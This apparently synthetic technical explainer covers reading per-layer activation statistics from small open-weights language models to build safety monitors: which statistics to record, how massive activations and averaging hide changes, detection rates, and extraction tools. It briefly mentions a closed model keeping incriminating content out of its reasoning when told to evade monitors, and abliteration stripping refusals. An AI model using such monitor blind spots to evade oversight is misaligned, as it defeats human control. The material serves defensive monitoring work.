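# Reading per-layer activation statistics from small open-weights language models to monitor safety

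## What can be read inside an open-weights model, and why one would watch it

In engineering, telemetry means measurements, such as an engine's oil pressure, that a running system records automatically and someone watches for signs of trouble. A language model can supply telemetry too. It calculates probabilities for the next piece of text by passing the text so far through a series of stages, called layers, and a program can copy and store the numbers each layer produces. Anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers, also called parameters, that are set during training and determine the calculation) can run the model on their own machine and record these intermediate values as well as the text. Models with roughly 0.5 to 14 billion parameters fit on a single graphics card or a good laptop, so individual researchers and small companies can do this.

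Activations are worth watching because a model's reply, and any reasoning it writes first, can look harmless while leaving out important parts of the computation that produced them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating content into its written reasoning, and that auditing methods beyond that reasoning have become more important. Those findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, and they concern a large closed model. They are a reason to look inside small models, but not evidence that small models conceal anything.

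### From tokens to probabilities

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For each token the model looks up a row in a table, the embedding matrix. The row is a vector, a list of numbers, usually between one thousand and a few thousand long in a small model. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the rest as a running sum. Write $x_i^{l}$ for the vector at token position $i$ after layer $l$, with $x_i^{0}$ for the embedding. A layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, makes two additions:

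$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l}(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^{l}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Attention (Attn) moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. For the token at position $i$, each head computes a weight for every position up to and including $i$, then adds up transformed copies of the vectors at those positions, each multiplied by its weight. The feed-forward network (FFN) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix.

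The vector $x_i^{l}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$. The running sum across layers is called the residual stream, and the difference $x_i^{l} - x_i^{l-1}$ is the layer update, the total that the layer's attention and feed-forward network added. Each layer adds to the stream rather than overwriting it, so a later layer can remove what an earlier one added only by adding its negative.

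Modern models rescale a copy of the hidden state before each attention or feed-forward step. This gives each step input of a standard size but leaves the hidden state itself unchanged. A model that works well can therefore have hidden states with a very large norm or a few enormous coordinates.

After the last layer the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The product is one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

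$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. The pass over the prompt, before the model has generated anything, is called the prefill.

A toy model with two-number vectors, one layer and a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, shows how an embedding becomes next-token probabilities. The embedding is (1, 0). Attention adds (0.5, 0.5) and the feed-forward network adds another (0.5, 0.5), so the final hidden state is (2, 1). If the unembedding columns for A, B and C are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), the logits are 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Applying the same unembedding and softmax to the state before the layer gives A a probability of 0.58, so A was already the most likely token and the layer raised its probability. Measurements of how decided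 the next token is at each depth use this method.

Because each logit is a sum of contributions from different parts of the model, the operator can also split it by origin. In the toy model, A's logit of 2 consists of 1 from the embedding, 0.5 from attention and 0.5 from the feed-forward network. Ferrando and colleagues write the same decomposition for a full model, with a separate term for every head and every layer. Real models rescale the stream once more before the unembedding, so the split is exact only if the scaling factor is treated as a constant.

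Some current models differ in part from this description. *Introducing Olmo Hybrid*, published in 2026 by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), counts Qwen3.5 among the hybrid models, which mix attention with recurrent layers that carry a running state forward along the text. The hidden states can still be read. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) recorded them from Qwen3.5 and seven other families using identical hooks, which are functions attached to part of a model that copy out its values during a run.

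In a looped model, which runs each token through some layers more than once, a layer number can refer to several readings. Inkling 2 Mini, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, has 24 layers in four blocks of six, and each token goes through the two middle blocks three times, according to the Russian news report *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026). A token thus makes 48 layer passes, and "the reading at layer 10" could be any of three numbers. The model has 26.4 billion parameters, more than the small models considered here, but its design is relevant because looping may let a model do more reasoning without writing it down, which is a reason to look inside. In a research version, going from one pass to three increased the length of tasks that the model could solve without written reasoning from 16 to 37 seconds. Thinking Machines says that the written reasoning became shorter and stayed readable.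 Nobody has yet independently confirmed the company's results.

### What the weights add to the text

A company that sells access to a closed model usually returns only text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. The customer cannot see hidden states and may not notice when the company swaps the model for a new version. With the weights on disk, the operator can freeze one version, run the same prompt through it a hundred times, record any layer and compare two copies. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, list the residual stream, attention patterns and feed-forward activations among the places to take readings. They also note that the monitoring built into mainstream serving software covers things like memory use, errors and processor load. A dashboard of that sort does not show the model's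 internal activations.

An open-weights release includes less than an open-source one. Kundu notes in *Google's Gemma 4 AI can run on smartphones, no Internet required* that Google released Gemma 4's parameters but not the full training pipeline, whereas the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires the training data and code. The operator of an open-weights model can therefore measure its activations but cannot look up which training examples produced a given reading.

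Permissive licences are another reason to check open-weights models. Alibaba released the Qwen3.5 weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which, according to VentureBeat, lets anyone modify and redistribute the models. A copy on a download site may therefore legally differ from the one Alibaba published.

Qwen3.5, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 are the small families that matter most here. Chen and colleagues measured Qwen3.5 at 0.8 and 9 billion parameters, among other sizes, and Gemma 3 at 4 billion. Gemma 3's successor, Gemma 4, has two phone-sized versions, E2B and E4B, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 puts free agentic AI on your phone*. The "E" stands for effective parameters, those active while the model runs. Olmo Hybrid has 7 billion parameters. The newest family is Olmicro, five models from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters that Ai2 released on 30 November 2026.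 Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* says the release includes training code and intermediate checkpoints, copies of each model saved during training, so a researcher can follow how a reading changes as the model learns. All five are base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or refuse harmful ones, so they are better suited to studying normal readings than to studying the loss of refusal.

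### What counts as one case

Before choosing a measurement, the operator must decide what the alarm should judge. Often it is a single prompt or reply. In that case, the operator can take the reading during the prefill and block the request before the model writes anything, or keep reading during generation and stop the reply partway through, a use Yu and colleagues have in mind for their software. Every token has its own hidden state, so one prompt can yield hundreds of readings per layer, and the operator must choose whether to use their average, their maximum, or only the last token's reading.

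Conversations are harder to judge, and so are runs by agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and call tools such as a browser or a command line. A user can spread a harmful request over ten turns that each look ordinary, and an agent can do damage through a series of actions that are each harmless. An alarm that checks each turn separately may miss both, and one that accumulates readings has to allow for readings that may change just because the text is getting longer.

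An operator can also use readings to check a downloaded model itself, rather than text from a user. The operator runs a fixed set of prompts through the copy and compares its readings with those of a trusted reference, looking for signs of tampering such as abliteration, an edit to the weights that removes the internal direction behind refusals. If the copy should match the original exactly, comparing the files is simpler and catches any change. Readings are useful when someone has openly changed the weights, for example by further training the model for customer service, and the operator wants to know whether the safety training survived.

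### What each reading needs beforehand

The readings that take the least computation are fixed statistics, formulas applied to the hidden states without any training. Those recorded by Chen and colleagues included the mean, the standard deviation, the largest value and estimates of the quantiles. These statistics have no common scale across models. The largest value they list is 122 for Qwen3.5-0.8B and 245,760 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Both models work normally, but the second value is about two thousand times the first, so a threshold taken from one model would be useless on the other.

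An anomaly score provides a scale for interpreting these statistics. The operator collects a calibration set of clean examples, records the normal range of the statistics or of the hidden states themselves, and scores each new input by its distance from that range. This requires no examples of attacks, so it can in principle catch new kinds. But a high score means only that an input is unlike the clean examples, so a harmless recipe in Icelandic could also score high if the calibration set held only English.

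Probes need the most preparation. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on labeled hidden states. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write examples of high-stakes exchanges, in which a model's output could have serious real consequences, and of low-stakes ones. They then trained probes to tell the two apart. The labels determine what a probe's result means. For example, a nurse's question about a maximum dose is high-stakes but entirely proper, so an operator would be wrong to treat this probe as a misuse detector.

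Any of these readings can serve any of the purposes above. For example, one can apply an anomaly score to a prompt, an agent run or a downloaded copy of the model, if the calibration set contains the same kind of item.

### Hits and false alarms

Most readings end in a single score, and an alarm goes off when the score crosses a threshold. Suppose an operator tests an alarm on 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts. The counts are invented:

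| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful prompts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of harmful prompts that trigger an alarm, here 80 / 100 = 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that trigger one, here 200 / 10,000 = 2%. Even with these rates, only 80 of the 280 alarms, or 29%, are for harmful prompts, because harmless prompts are so much more common. McKenzie and colleagues used balanced test sets. With 10,000 prompts of each kind and the same two rates, 98% of alarms would be correct.

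Both rates rise as the threshold falls, so a single pair of rates describes only one threshold. AUROC summarizes all thresholds in one number, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. If two harmful prompts score 9 and 6 and three harmless ones score 7, 3 and 1, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six harmful-harmless pairs (all except 6 against 7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

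A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many cases at a low false-positive rate, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones no operator would use. The probe design that McKenzie and colleagues chose had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate. The best language model they used as a classifier caught 55%. They concluded that neither was suitable as a standalone monitor where false alarms directly affect users, but that a probe could work as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a more compute-intensive check.

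These rates also depend on what the operator counts as a case. Suppose an alarm with a false-positive rate of 1% per turn is applied to an agent run of 50 harmless turns. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. In the check of downloaded models, each case is an entire model, so test cases are scarce. With twelve unaltered copies to test on, the smallest measurable false-positive rate above zero is one in twelve.

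## Which numbers to record at each layer

With a few statistics per hidden state, an operator can track its magnitude, how much each layer changes it, and how settled the next-token prediction already is. In the formulas below, $x^{l}$ is the hidden state of one token after layer $l$, $x_k$ is one of its $d$ coordinates, and $L$ is the number of layers.

### The size of one hidden state

The mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square (RMS) and the activation norm all describe the vector as a whole:

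$$\mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k (x_k-\mu)^2} \qquad \text{RMS} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2} \qquad \|x\| = \sqrt{\sum_k x_k^2}$$

The mean changes when many coordinates shift in the same direction, but it can stay near zero while the activation vector grows, because positive and negative coordinates cancel. The standard deviation measures spread around the mean, and the RMS measures the typical size of a coordinate regardless of sign. The activation norm is the length of the vector.

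In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) expect the norm of the residual stream to grow with depth, because every layer adds to it. Later layers could produce larger outputs to keep pace, but weight decay, a penalty on large weights used in most training, discourages this. An operator therefore needs a separate normal range for each layer.

The largest absolute value, $\max_k |x_k|$, gives the size of the most extreme coordinate. Its ratio to the median absolute value of the same vector measures how far that coordinate stands above the rest. Chen and colleagues identify massive activations with a test from earlier work, which requires an absolute value above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median. A coordinate in Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 7,968, which met the first condition but failed the second because the median in that token's vector was 13.9,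 making the ratio only about 570.

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related quantity, each coordinate's share of the squared norm, $x_k^2 / \|x\|^2$. The shares add up to 1, so if the largest is 0.99, one coordinate accounts for nearly all of the squared norm.

### The change from one layer to the next

The layer update is $u^{l} = x^{l} - x^{l-1}$. Its relative size compares it with the vector it modifies, and the cosine between adjacent layers compares the two directions:

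$$r^{l} = \frac{\|u^{l}\|}{\|x^{l-1}\|} \qquad\qquad c^{l} = \frac{x^{l-1}\cdot x^{l}}{\|x^{l-1}\|\,\|x^{l}\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A layer that only doubles the hidden state has a relative update of 1 and a cosine of 1.

The cosine can also be used to compare the same layer on two inputs. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that a single typo rotated the hidden state at that position by 43 to 56 degrees on average, while the norm stayed about the same. A monitor that recorded only norms would have missed the change. The paper gives degrees because cosines differ little between small angles. A 30-degree rotation moves the vector about three times as far as a 10-degree one, but the cosines are 0.866 and 0.985.

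Csordás and colleagues also measure the cosine between the update and the stream it is added to. They interpret a positive value to mean that the update strengthens something already in the stream, a negative value to mean that it erases something there, and zero to mean that it writes something new. They note that this interpretation is approximate. If a layer erases one feature and writes another, the cosine does not show the new one.

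### The path through all the layers

The hidden states of one token, taken in layer order, form a path. He, Homan and Hinzen (2026), in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, measured such paths in Qwen3-4B. Path length $P$ adds up all the steps, and chord length $C$ is the direct distance between the ends:

$$P = \sum_{l=2}^{L}\|x^{l}-x^{l-1}\| \qquad\qquad C = \|x^{L}-x^{1}\|$$

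The ratio $P/C$ is 1 for a straight path and larger for an indirect one. The turning angle is the angle between consecutive updates:

$$\theta^{l} = \arccos\frac{u^{l}\cdot u^{l+1}}{\|u^{l}\|\,\|u^{l+1}\|}$$

Path length and turning angle are separate properties. *Curved Inference* (2025) points out that a model's activations can move far without turning sharply, or vice versa.

Path lengths from two papers may not be comparable, even for the same model, because the papers may start measuring at different points. He et al. leave out the embedding and start at the first layer's output. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) keeps the embedding as layer 0 to include the change from the raw token to its first contextual form.

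Curvature values are not always comparable between papers, because the definitions differ. Pandey and colleagues use the turning angle, so a straight path scores 0. He and colleagues use one minus the cosine of that angle, which is also 0 for a straight path. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) uses the cosine itself, so a straight path scores 1. *Geometry of Divergence* follows the hidden state from one conversation turn to the next at a fixed layer, and *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) follows it from one token to the next, so neither measures turning across depth.

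### A worked example

Suppose a model with four coordinates produces the following hidden states for one token.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hidden state | (1, 2, 2, 0) | (2, 2, 1, 0) | (2, 2, 1, 40) |
| Mean | 1.25 | 1.25 | 11.25 |
| Standard deviation | 0.83 | 0.83 | 16.6 |
| RMS | 1.5 | 1.5 | 20.1 |
| Activation norm | 3 | 3 | 40.1 |
| Largest absolute value | 2 | 2 | 40 |
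| Ratio to median absolute value | 1.3 | 1.3 | 20 |
| Largest share of squared norm | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| Relative size of update | – | 0.47 | 13.3 |
| Cosine with previous layer | – | 0.89 | 0.07 |

Layer 2 holds the same four numbers as layer 1 in a different order, so every statistic that measures size is the same for both layers, and only the update and the cosine show the change.

At layer 3 one coordinate goes from 0 to 40 and the other three don't change, but every statistic in the table jumps. A cosine of 0.07 would normally suggest that the layer had replaced almost the whole vector, but the cosine over the first three coordinates alone is exactly 1. The path statistics have the opposite problem, because they hide a sharp turn. The two steps have lengths 1.4 and 40, so the path length is 41.4, the chord is 40.0 and their ratio is 1.03. That ratio suggests a nearly straight path,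 but the path turns 90 degrees. The first step is too short to affect the ratio much.

If a fourth layer changes the state to (1, 2, 2, 40), it undoes what layer 2 did. Its update is as long as layer 2's, but its relative size is 0.04 instead of 0.47, and the cosine is 0.999 instead of 0.89. One huge coordinate produces an alarming reading at the layer where it appears, then makes ordinary changes look small for as long as it stays.

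In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured this effect in four older models, including GPT-2 and XLNet. They split the cosine between two vectors into one term per coordinate, $x_k y_k / (\|x\|\|y\|)$, and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. Between one and five coordinates often dominated the total, and in two layers of XLNet a single coordinate supplied more than 99% of it. When they set coordinates to zero one at a time, the dominant coordinates were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions. A large change in cosine is therefore weak evidence that the model's behavior will change.

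The simplest precaution is to record, next to every norm and cosine, the largest coordinate's share of the squared norm. When that share is close to 1, the operator can recompute the cosine without that coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel instead standardize each coordinate by subtracting its average over a body of text and dividing by its standard deviation.

### How many directions carry the variance

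The participation ratio describes a set of hidden states rather than a single one. The operator collects, say, the vectors of 200 prompts at one layer and computes their covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ give the variance along each of its main directions. The participation ratio is

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The participation ratio estimates how many directions the activations at a layer vary along. It is the square of the sum of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. Four equal eigenvalues give 4, while eigenvalues of 100, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.06, because nearly all the variance lies along one direction. The ratio cannot exceed the number of prompts minus one, so only values from sets of similar size are comparable. It also depends on how varied the prompts are. In *Geometric and Behavioral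 Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) computed it from the last token of each prompt at every layer, alongside five other estimates of the same property, and treated agreement among all six as evidence that a result was robust.

Such estimates can have similar names but very different values. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) compares two that use an entropy instead of the sums above. The covariance effective rank computes the entropy from the eigenvalues. RankMe computes it from the singular values of the data, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues if the data are centered. For the eigenvalues 100, 1, 1 and 1, the covariance effective rank is 1.2 and RankMe on centered data is 2.2.

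In a real model the gap can be much wider. At layer 14 of an unmodified Qwen3-0.6B, Wang found that one direction carried 99.5% of the variance. The effective rank was 1.06 out of a possible 1,024, and RankMe was 120. When Wang divided every token's vector by its own RMS, the effective rank rose to 309. Without that step, the effective rank was already so low that it could hardly have fallen further, whatever happened to the model.

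### How decided the next token is

Decoding an earlier layer's hidden state, as in the three-token toy model of the previous section, is called the logit lens. In a real model it includes the final rescaling. The entropy of the resulting probabilities $p_k^{l}$ measures how undecided the layer's prediction is:

$$H^{l} = -\sum_k p_k^{l} \ln p_k^{l}$$

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and $\ln V$ when all $V$ tokens are equally likely. In the toy model, where the maximum is 1.10, entropy falls from 0.98 before the layer to 0.83 after it.

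A middle layer's decoded probabilities can have low entropy even when a later layer ranks a different token first. Csordás and colleagues therefore compare each layer's probabilities with the model's final ones. They use the KL divergence, $\sum_k p_k \ln (p_k / q_k)$, which is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ are identical, and count how many of the top five tokens the two distributions share.

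A huge coordinate can also distort this reading. The final rescaling divides the vector by its RMS, which rises from 1.5 to 20.1 at layer 3 in the worked example. If a token's unembedding column has a zero in the fourth coordinate, its logit shrinks to about a thirteenth of its previous size. The probabilities of all such tokens move closer together, so entropy rises even though the first three coordinates have not changed.

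Attention has an entropy of its own. If a head at position $i$ gives weight $a_{ij}$ to each position $j$ up to $i$, its entropy is

$$E_i = -\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \ln a_{ij}$$

Attention entropy is 0 for a head that puts all its weight on one token and $\ln i$ for a head that spreads its weight evenly over $i$ tokens. The maximum grows with the length of the text, so dividing by $\ln i$ (from the second token on) makes positions easier to compare. Averaging over a layer's heads can hide a change in one of them. In a hybrid model such as Qwen3.5, the recurrent layers have no attention entropy to record.

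### Readings that repeat each other

Many of these statistics follow from others by arithmetic. The activation norm is the RMS times $\sqrt{d}$, and the squared RMS is the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation. The size of an update follows from the norms on either side of it and the cosine between them:

$$\|u^{l}\|^2 = \|x^{l-1}\|^2 + \|x^{l}\|^2 - 2\,\|x^{l-1}\|\,\|x^{l}\|\,c^{l}$$

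For the step from layer 2 to layer 3 in the worked example, the squared size of the update is 9 + 1,609 − 18 = 1,600, so the update has size 40. An operator who stores norms and cosines could therefore reconstruct the sizes of the updates and the path length, but only if the stored values have enough decimal places. At the imagined fourth layer, a cosine rounded to 0.999 would give an update of size 1.8 instead of 1.4.

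If an operator combines readings into one score, including two versions of the same measurement counts it twice. The two versions agree because they are algebraically related, so their agreement only appears to confirm the result.

A small tool announced on the Hugging Face forum shows how easily such overlaps arise. *Prototype of LIMEN Runtime Audit* presents version 0.1 of an open-source toolkit that takes exported hidden states, and optionally the output logits, and reports nine metrics:

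| LIMEN metric | What it measures | Relation to other readings |
|---|---|---|
| Path length | Total movement across layers | Sum of the update norms |
| Displacement | Distance from first to last layer | Same as chord length |
| Tortuosity | How indirect the route is | Path length divided by displacement |
| Mean speed | Average change between adjacent layers | Path length divided by number of steps |
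| Speed variability | How unevenly the state changes | Depends on the same update norms |
| Mean acceleration | How much the movement itself changes | Depends on step sizes and turning |
| Turning angle | How much the direction changes | Independent of step size |
| Entropy | Uncertainty of the output probabilities | Logit-lens entropy at the last layer |
| Top-1/top-2 margin | Gap between the two likeliest tokens | Related to entropy but not fixed by it |

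Mean speed adds no information beyond path length when every run has the same number of layers, and tortuosity adds none beyond path length and displacement together. Entropy and margin are both worth recording. For example, the probabilities (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) have the same margin, 0.2, but entropies of 0.67 and 1.33.

The list omits the activation norm and the largest coordinate, so it would not by itself show that one coordinate had caused a jump in path length. The tool's developer calls it descriptive and says its measurements do not establish reasoning, causes or answer quality. A commenter in the forum thread recommends adding the norm and defining what the tool reports when a metric has no value. For example, if a layer changes nothing, its update has no direction, so there is no turning angle. The commenter suggests reporting an empty value with the reason.

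### Which tokens to read

The last prompt token is convenient to read because attention can bring it information from the whole prompt, and its hidden state is ready before the model writes anything. *Geometry of Divergence* reads the final token of the user's input, but chat software often adds a marker after it to open the model's turn, so "last" needs a definition. The marker is the same for every prompt, so differences in its hidden state come from the preceding text. Differences at the user's final token can also come from the token itself, which may be a question mark in one prompt and a name in another.

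Recording statistics at each generated token shows how a reply develops but produces a new set of numbers for every token. A mean over tokens gives a single number but dilutes brief events. One odd token among 200 shifts the mean by only 1/200 of that token's deviation. A maximum preserves the event but tends to be higher for longer texts, which have more chances of an extreme value.

Pandey and colleagues average the hidden-state vectors over all tokens. They prefer this to using the last token because it depends less on position and suits prompts of different lengths. The norm of an average vector can differ from the average of the tokens' norms. For example, two tokens with states (3, 0) and (−3, 0) have an average norm of 3, but their average vector is (0, 0), which has a norm of 0.

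Tokens with massive activations make both the mean and the maximum norm insensitive to changes in other tokens. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B the hidden state of such a token keeps nearly the same norm and direction across the middle layers and different inputs. Suppose nine tokens have norms of 30 and a tenth has a norm of 10,000, giving a mean of 1,027. If the nine ordinary norms double, the maximum stays the same and the mean rises by less than 3%. An operator can avoid this by recording the extreme token separately or using the median over tokens.

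This may affect Pandey and colleagues' measurements. Their prompts were 5 to 15 tokens long, so a single token with a very large activation could account for much of the average over a prompt. One of their three models was Qwen2.5-1.5B, in which *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000.

### Raw or relative values

Raw norms and distances keep information about scale, which may itself indicate a problem. Relative values, such as the size of an update divided by the norm before the update, are easier to compare across layers. The forum reply recommends recording both, along with the norm. If a raw reading predicts some behavior and its relative version does not, the predictive signal is probably the overall scale of the activations, and the norm alone might predict the behavior equally well.

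Dividing by the norm does not remove the influence of a huge coordinate, as the fourth layer of the worked example showed. Standardizing each coordinate can, but the operator then has to store a mean and standard deviation for every coordinate at every layer. He et al. standardized coordinates before measuring distances between words but left them unscaled when computing paths across layers, so their path ratios for Qwen3-4B may reflect massive activations in the tokens that have them.

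Another option is to center the hidden states by subtracting the layer's average. This removes a large value that all tokens share, but not one that appears in a single token. *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs* (Jeong, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of centering called bias-centered monitoring before summarizing each token's path through the layers.

### One number or the whole layer profile

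A layer profile lists one statistic for all layers in order. Relative updates of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have the same average as 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, although the first model makes its largest update in the first layer and the second makes it in the last. Jung and Jung's *Tracing Logit Trajectories Across Layer Depth* reports that methods which reduce layer-by-layer changes to a single number often obscure consistent patterns across depth. Chen and colleagues found that naming the layer with the largest activation was less informative than giving the whole profile, since the peak could fall early, in the middle or late even within one model family.

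A profile of ten statistics at 28 layers has 280 numbers per token, and the operator needs more clean examples to learn what is normal for all of them. A detector can also overfit to the layers where it first saw a fault. The same forum reply describes an informal test on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and its 1.5-billion-parameter version. The test damaged the computation at early, middle or late layers, for instance by skipping a layer. When the damage was at a depth absent from the detector's training data, summary numbers alone reached AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.72, while a broader set of readings reached 0.59 and 0.58. Nobody has replicated the test, and artificial damage is not unsafe behavior, but the result is a reason to store a few summary numbers as well as the profile.

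## Getting the numbers out of a running model

A model's software normally overwrites each hidden state soon after the next layer uses it. To keep the states, an operator can configure the software to return them, attach code to the model that saves them, or use a serving engine with an export function. These methods differ in which internal values they can read and how much they slow the model.

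### The hidden-states option in Transformers

In Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used Python library for running open-weights models, setting `output_hidden_states=True` makes the model return its hidden states along with its predictions. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes the result as a tuple with one more entry than the model has layers. Each entry holds one vector per token for every text in the batch. The extra entry, at index 0, is normally the embedding, so entry 1 is the output of the first layer.

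The library can also return logits and attention weights, but not other values from inside a layer, such as the state between attention and the feed-forward network. The main drawback is memory use. In tests on an 80 GB graphics card, Yu and colleagues found that the built-in option ran out of memory at a batch of 64 texts, because it moved the states off the card only after the whole batch had finished. A hand-written loop that generated one token at a time and moved the states off the card at each step worked, but increased the running time by 20.0 to 42.5%.

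The prefill is enough for scoring prompts. A reply in the forum thread *Prototype of LIMEN Runtime Audit* recommends using a single full prefill pass as the reference for checking other ways of getting the numbers.

### PyTorch forward hooks

Most open models run on PyTorch, a library that builds a model out of nested modules. A layer is a module, and so is the attention block inside it. PyTorch calls a forward hook each time a given module finishes and passes the hook the module's input and output. The hook can save these values or compute a norm immediately. It does not receive intermediate values that the module's code computes.

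The operator also has to know what the module returns. In Transformers, a hook on a whole layer usually receives the residual stream. *VERS* (2026) notes that the serving engine vLLM keeps the hidden state and the residual in separate tensors, so the hook must add them to get the full stream.

Hooks are slow because the GPU's work has to be scheduled around a Python function. Yu and colleagues measured 34.0 to 59.8% extra running time with seven hooks per layer. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) followed hidden states through long reasoning texts, and saving those states during generation took more computing than any other step. The local runs took weeks to months and left about 3 TB of data.

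Replaying finished text avoids most of this slowdown. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) generated replies at full speed in vLLM, then passed each finished text through the model once with hooks attached. Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, this single pass reproduces the states from generation, apart from numerical differences.

*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* also relied on replay, and found small but significant differences in token probabilities between vLLM and Transformers. *STONIC* (2026), a protocol for profiling models' values, forbids replay and takes its readings during generation. Replay happens after a reply has been generated, too late to stop it. It suits collecting calibration data, but an operator who then monitors live in another engine should first check that the two engines give similar readings on the same texts.

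### TransformerLens and NNsight

TransformerLens is a research library with its own implementation of the transformer. It gives internal values standard names, so the same analysis code can run on any supported model. Yu and colleagues consider it unsuitable for production because of that custom implementation.

NNsight works on existing PyTorch models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Wallace and Bau, 2024) presents it alongside a shared computing service that can run a researcher's experiments remotely. The service helps most when a model is too large for the researcher's own hardware, which is rarely the case at 14 billion parameters or fewer. NNsight gives access to all the values that PyTorch hooks do, and more, but it was slower in Yu and colleagues' tests, adding 54.1 to 71.2% to the running time.

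The developers of a competing tool, *vLLM-Lens*, timed TransformerLens by generating 1,000 replies with a 30-billion-parameter model and recording one layer. TransformerLens took 44.8 times as long as their tool and plain Transformers took 8.1 times as long, so TransformerLens took about five and a half times as long as plain Transformers. The developers said they had tuned their own tool on the same computers. For a study of a few hundred prompts, the difference hardly matters, and TransformerLens's standard names may justify the extra time.

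### What serving engines expose

vLLM is an open-source engine for serving many users at once. It packs tokens from several requests into one pass and records the GPU's operations as a CUDA graph, a fixed sequence that the GPU can replay without going back to Python. An ordinary hook is a Python function, so it cannot run inside the replay.

vLLM has had its own feature for exporting hidden states since version 0.18. Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that the feature reuses machinery from speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the main model checks them. Some draft models need the main model's hidden states as input, so vLLM already had a channel for moving them. The export feature connects a dummy draft model to this channel. The dummy stores the states without proposing useful tokens, and another component writes the states to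 a file for each request.

The operator chooses the layers. By default the file covers only the prompt, but vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* now lists an option to include generated tokens. The feature cannot export values from inside a layer, and it does not work with chunked prefill, which processes a long prompt in pieces. According to IBM's *vLLM.hook*, the feature also leaves less GPU memory for serving requests. vLLM returns the file's location with the finished output, so to block a bad prompt the operator has to request a single token, check the file, and then request the full reply.

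The plug-in vLLM-Lens reads only the residual stream and ran about 20% slower than plain vLLM in its developers' test. IBM's plug-in, vLLM Hook, reads hidden states as well as queries and keys, the vectors from which attention computes its weights. Yu and colleagues found an early version unusable for live serving because, even at one request per second, users waited 10 to 15 times as long for the first token. In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) have since built the capture into the CUDA graph and claim only a small overhead during generation. The older measurements do not apply to this version, so an operator should time it before ruling it out.

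NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM engine has a debugging interface that can output internal values. At one request per second, Qwen3-4B took 9.3 milliseconds per generated token with this interface on, compared with 4.5 milliseconds in vLLM without monitoring. Code written for the interface does not work in other engines.

### How DMI-Lib keeps copying off the critical path

DMI-Lib, the software that Yu and colleagues built, separates capturing a value from moving it off the GPU.

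1. **Hook point.** The operator adds two lines to the model's code where a reading should come from. When the computation gets there, the GPU copies the value to another part of its own memory and continues. No Python function runs, so the copy can be part of a CUDA graph.
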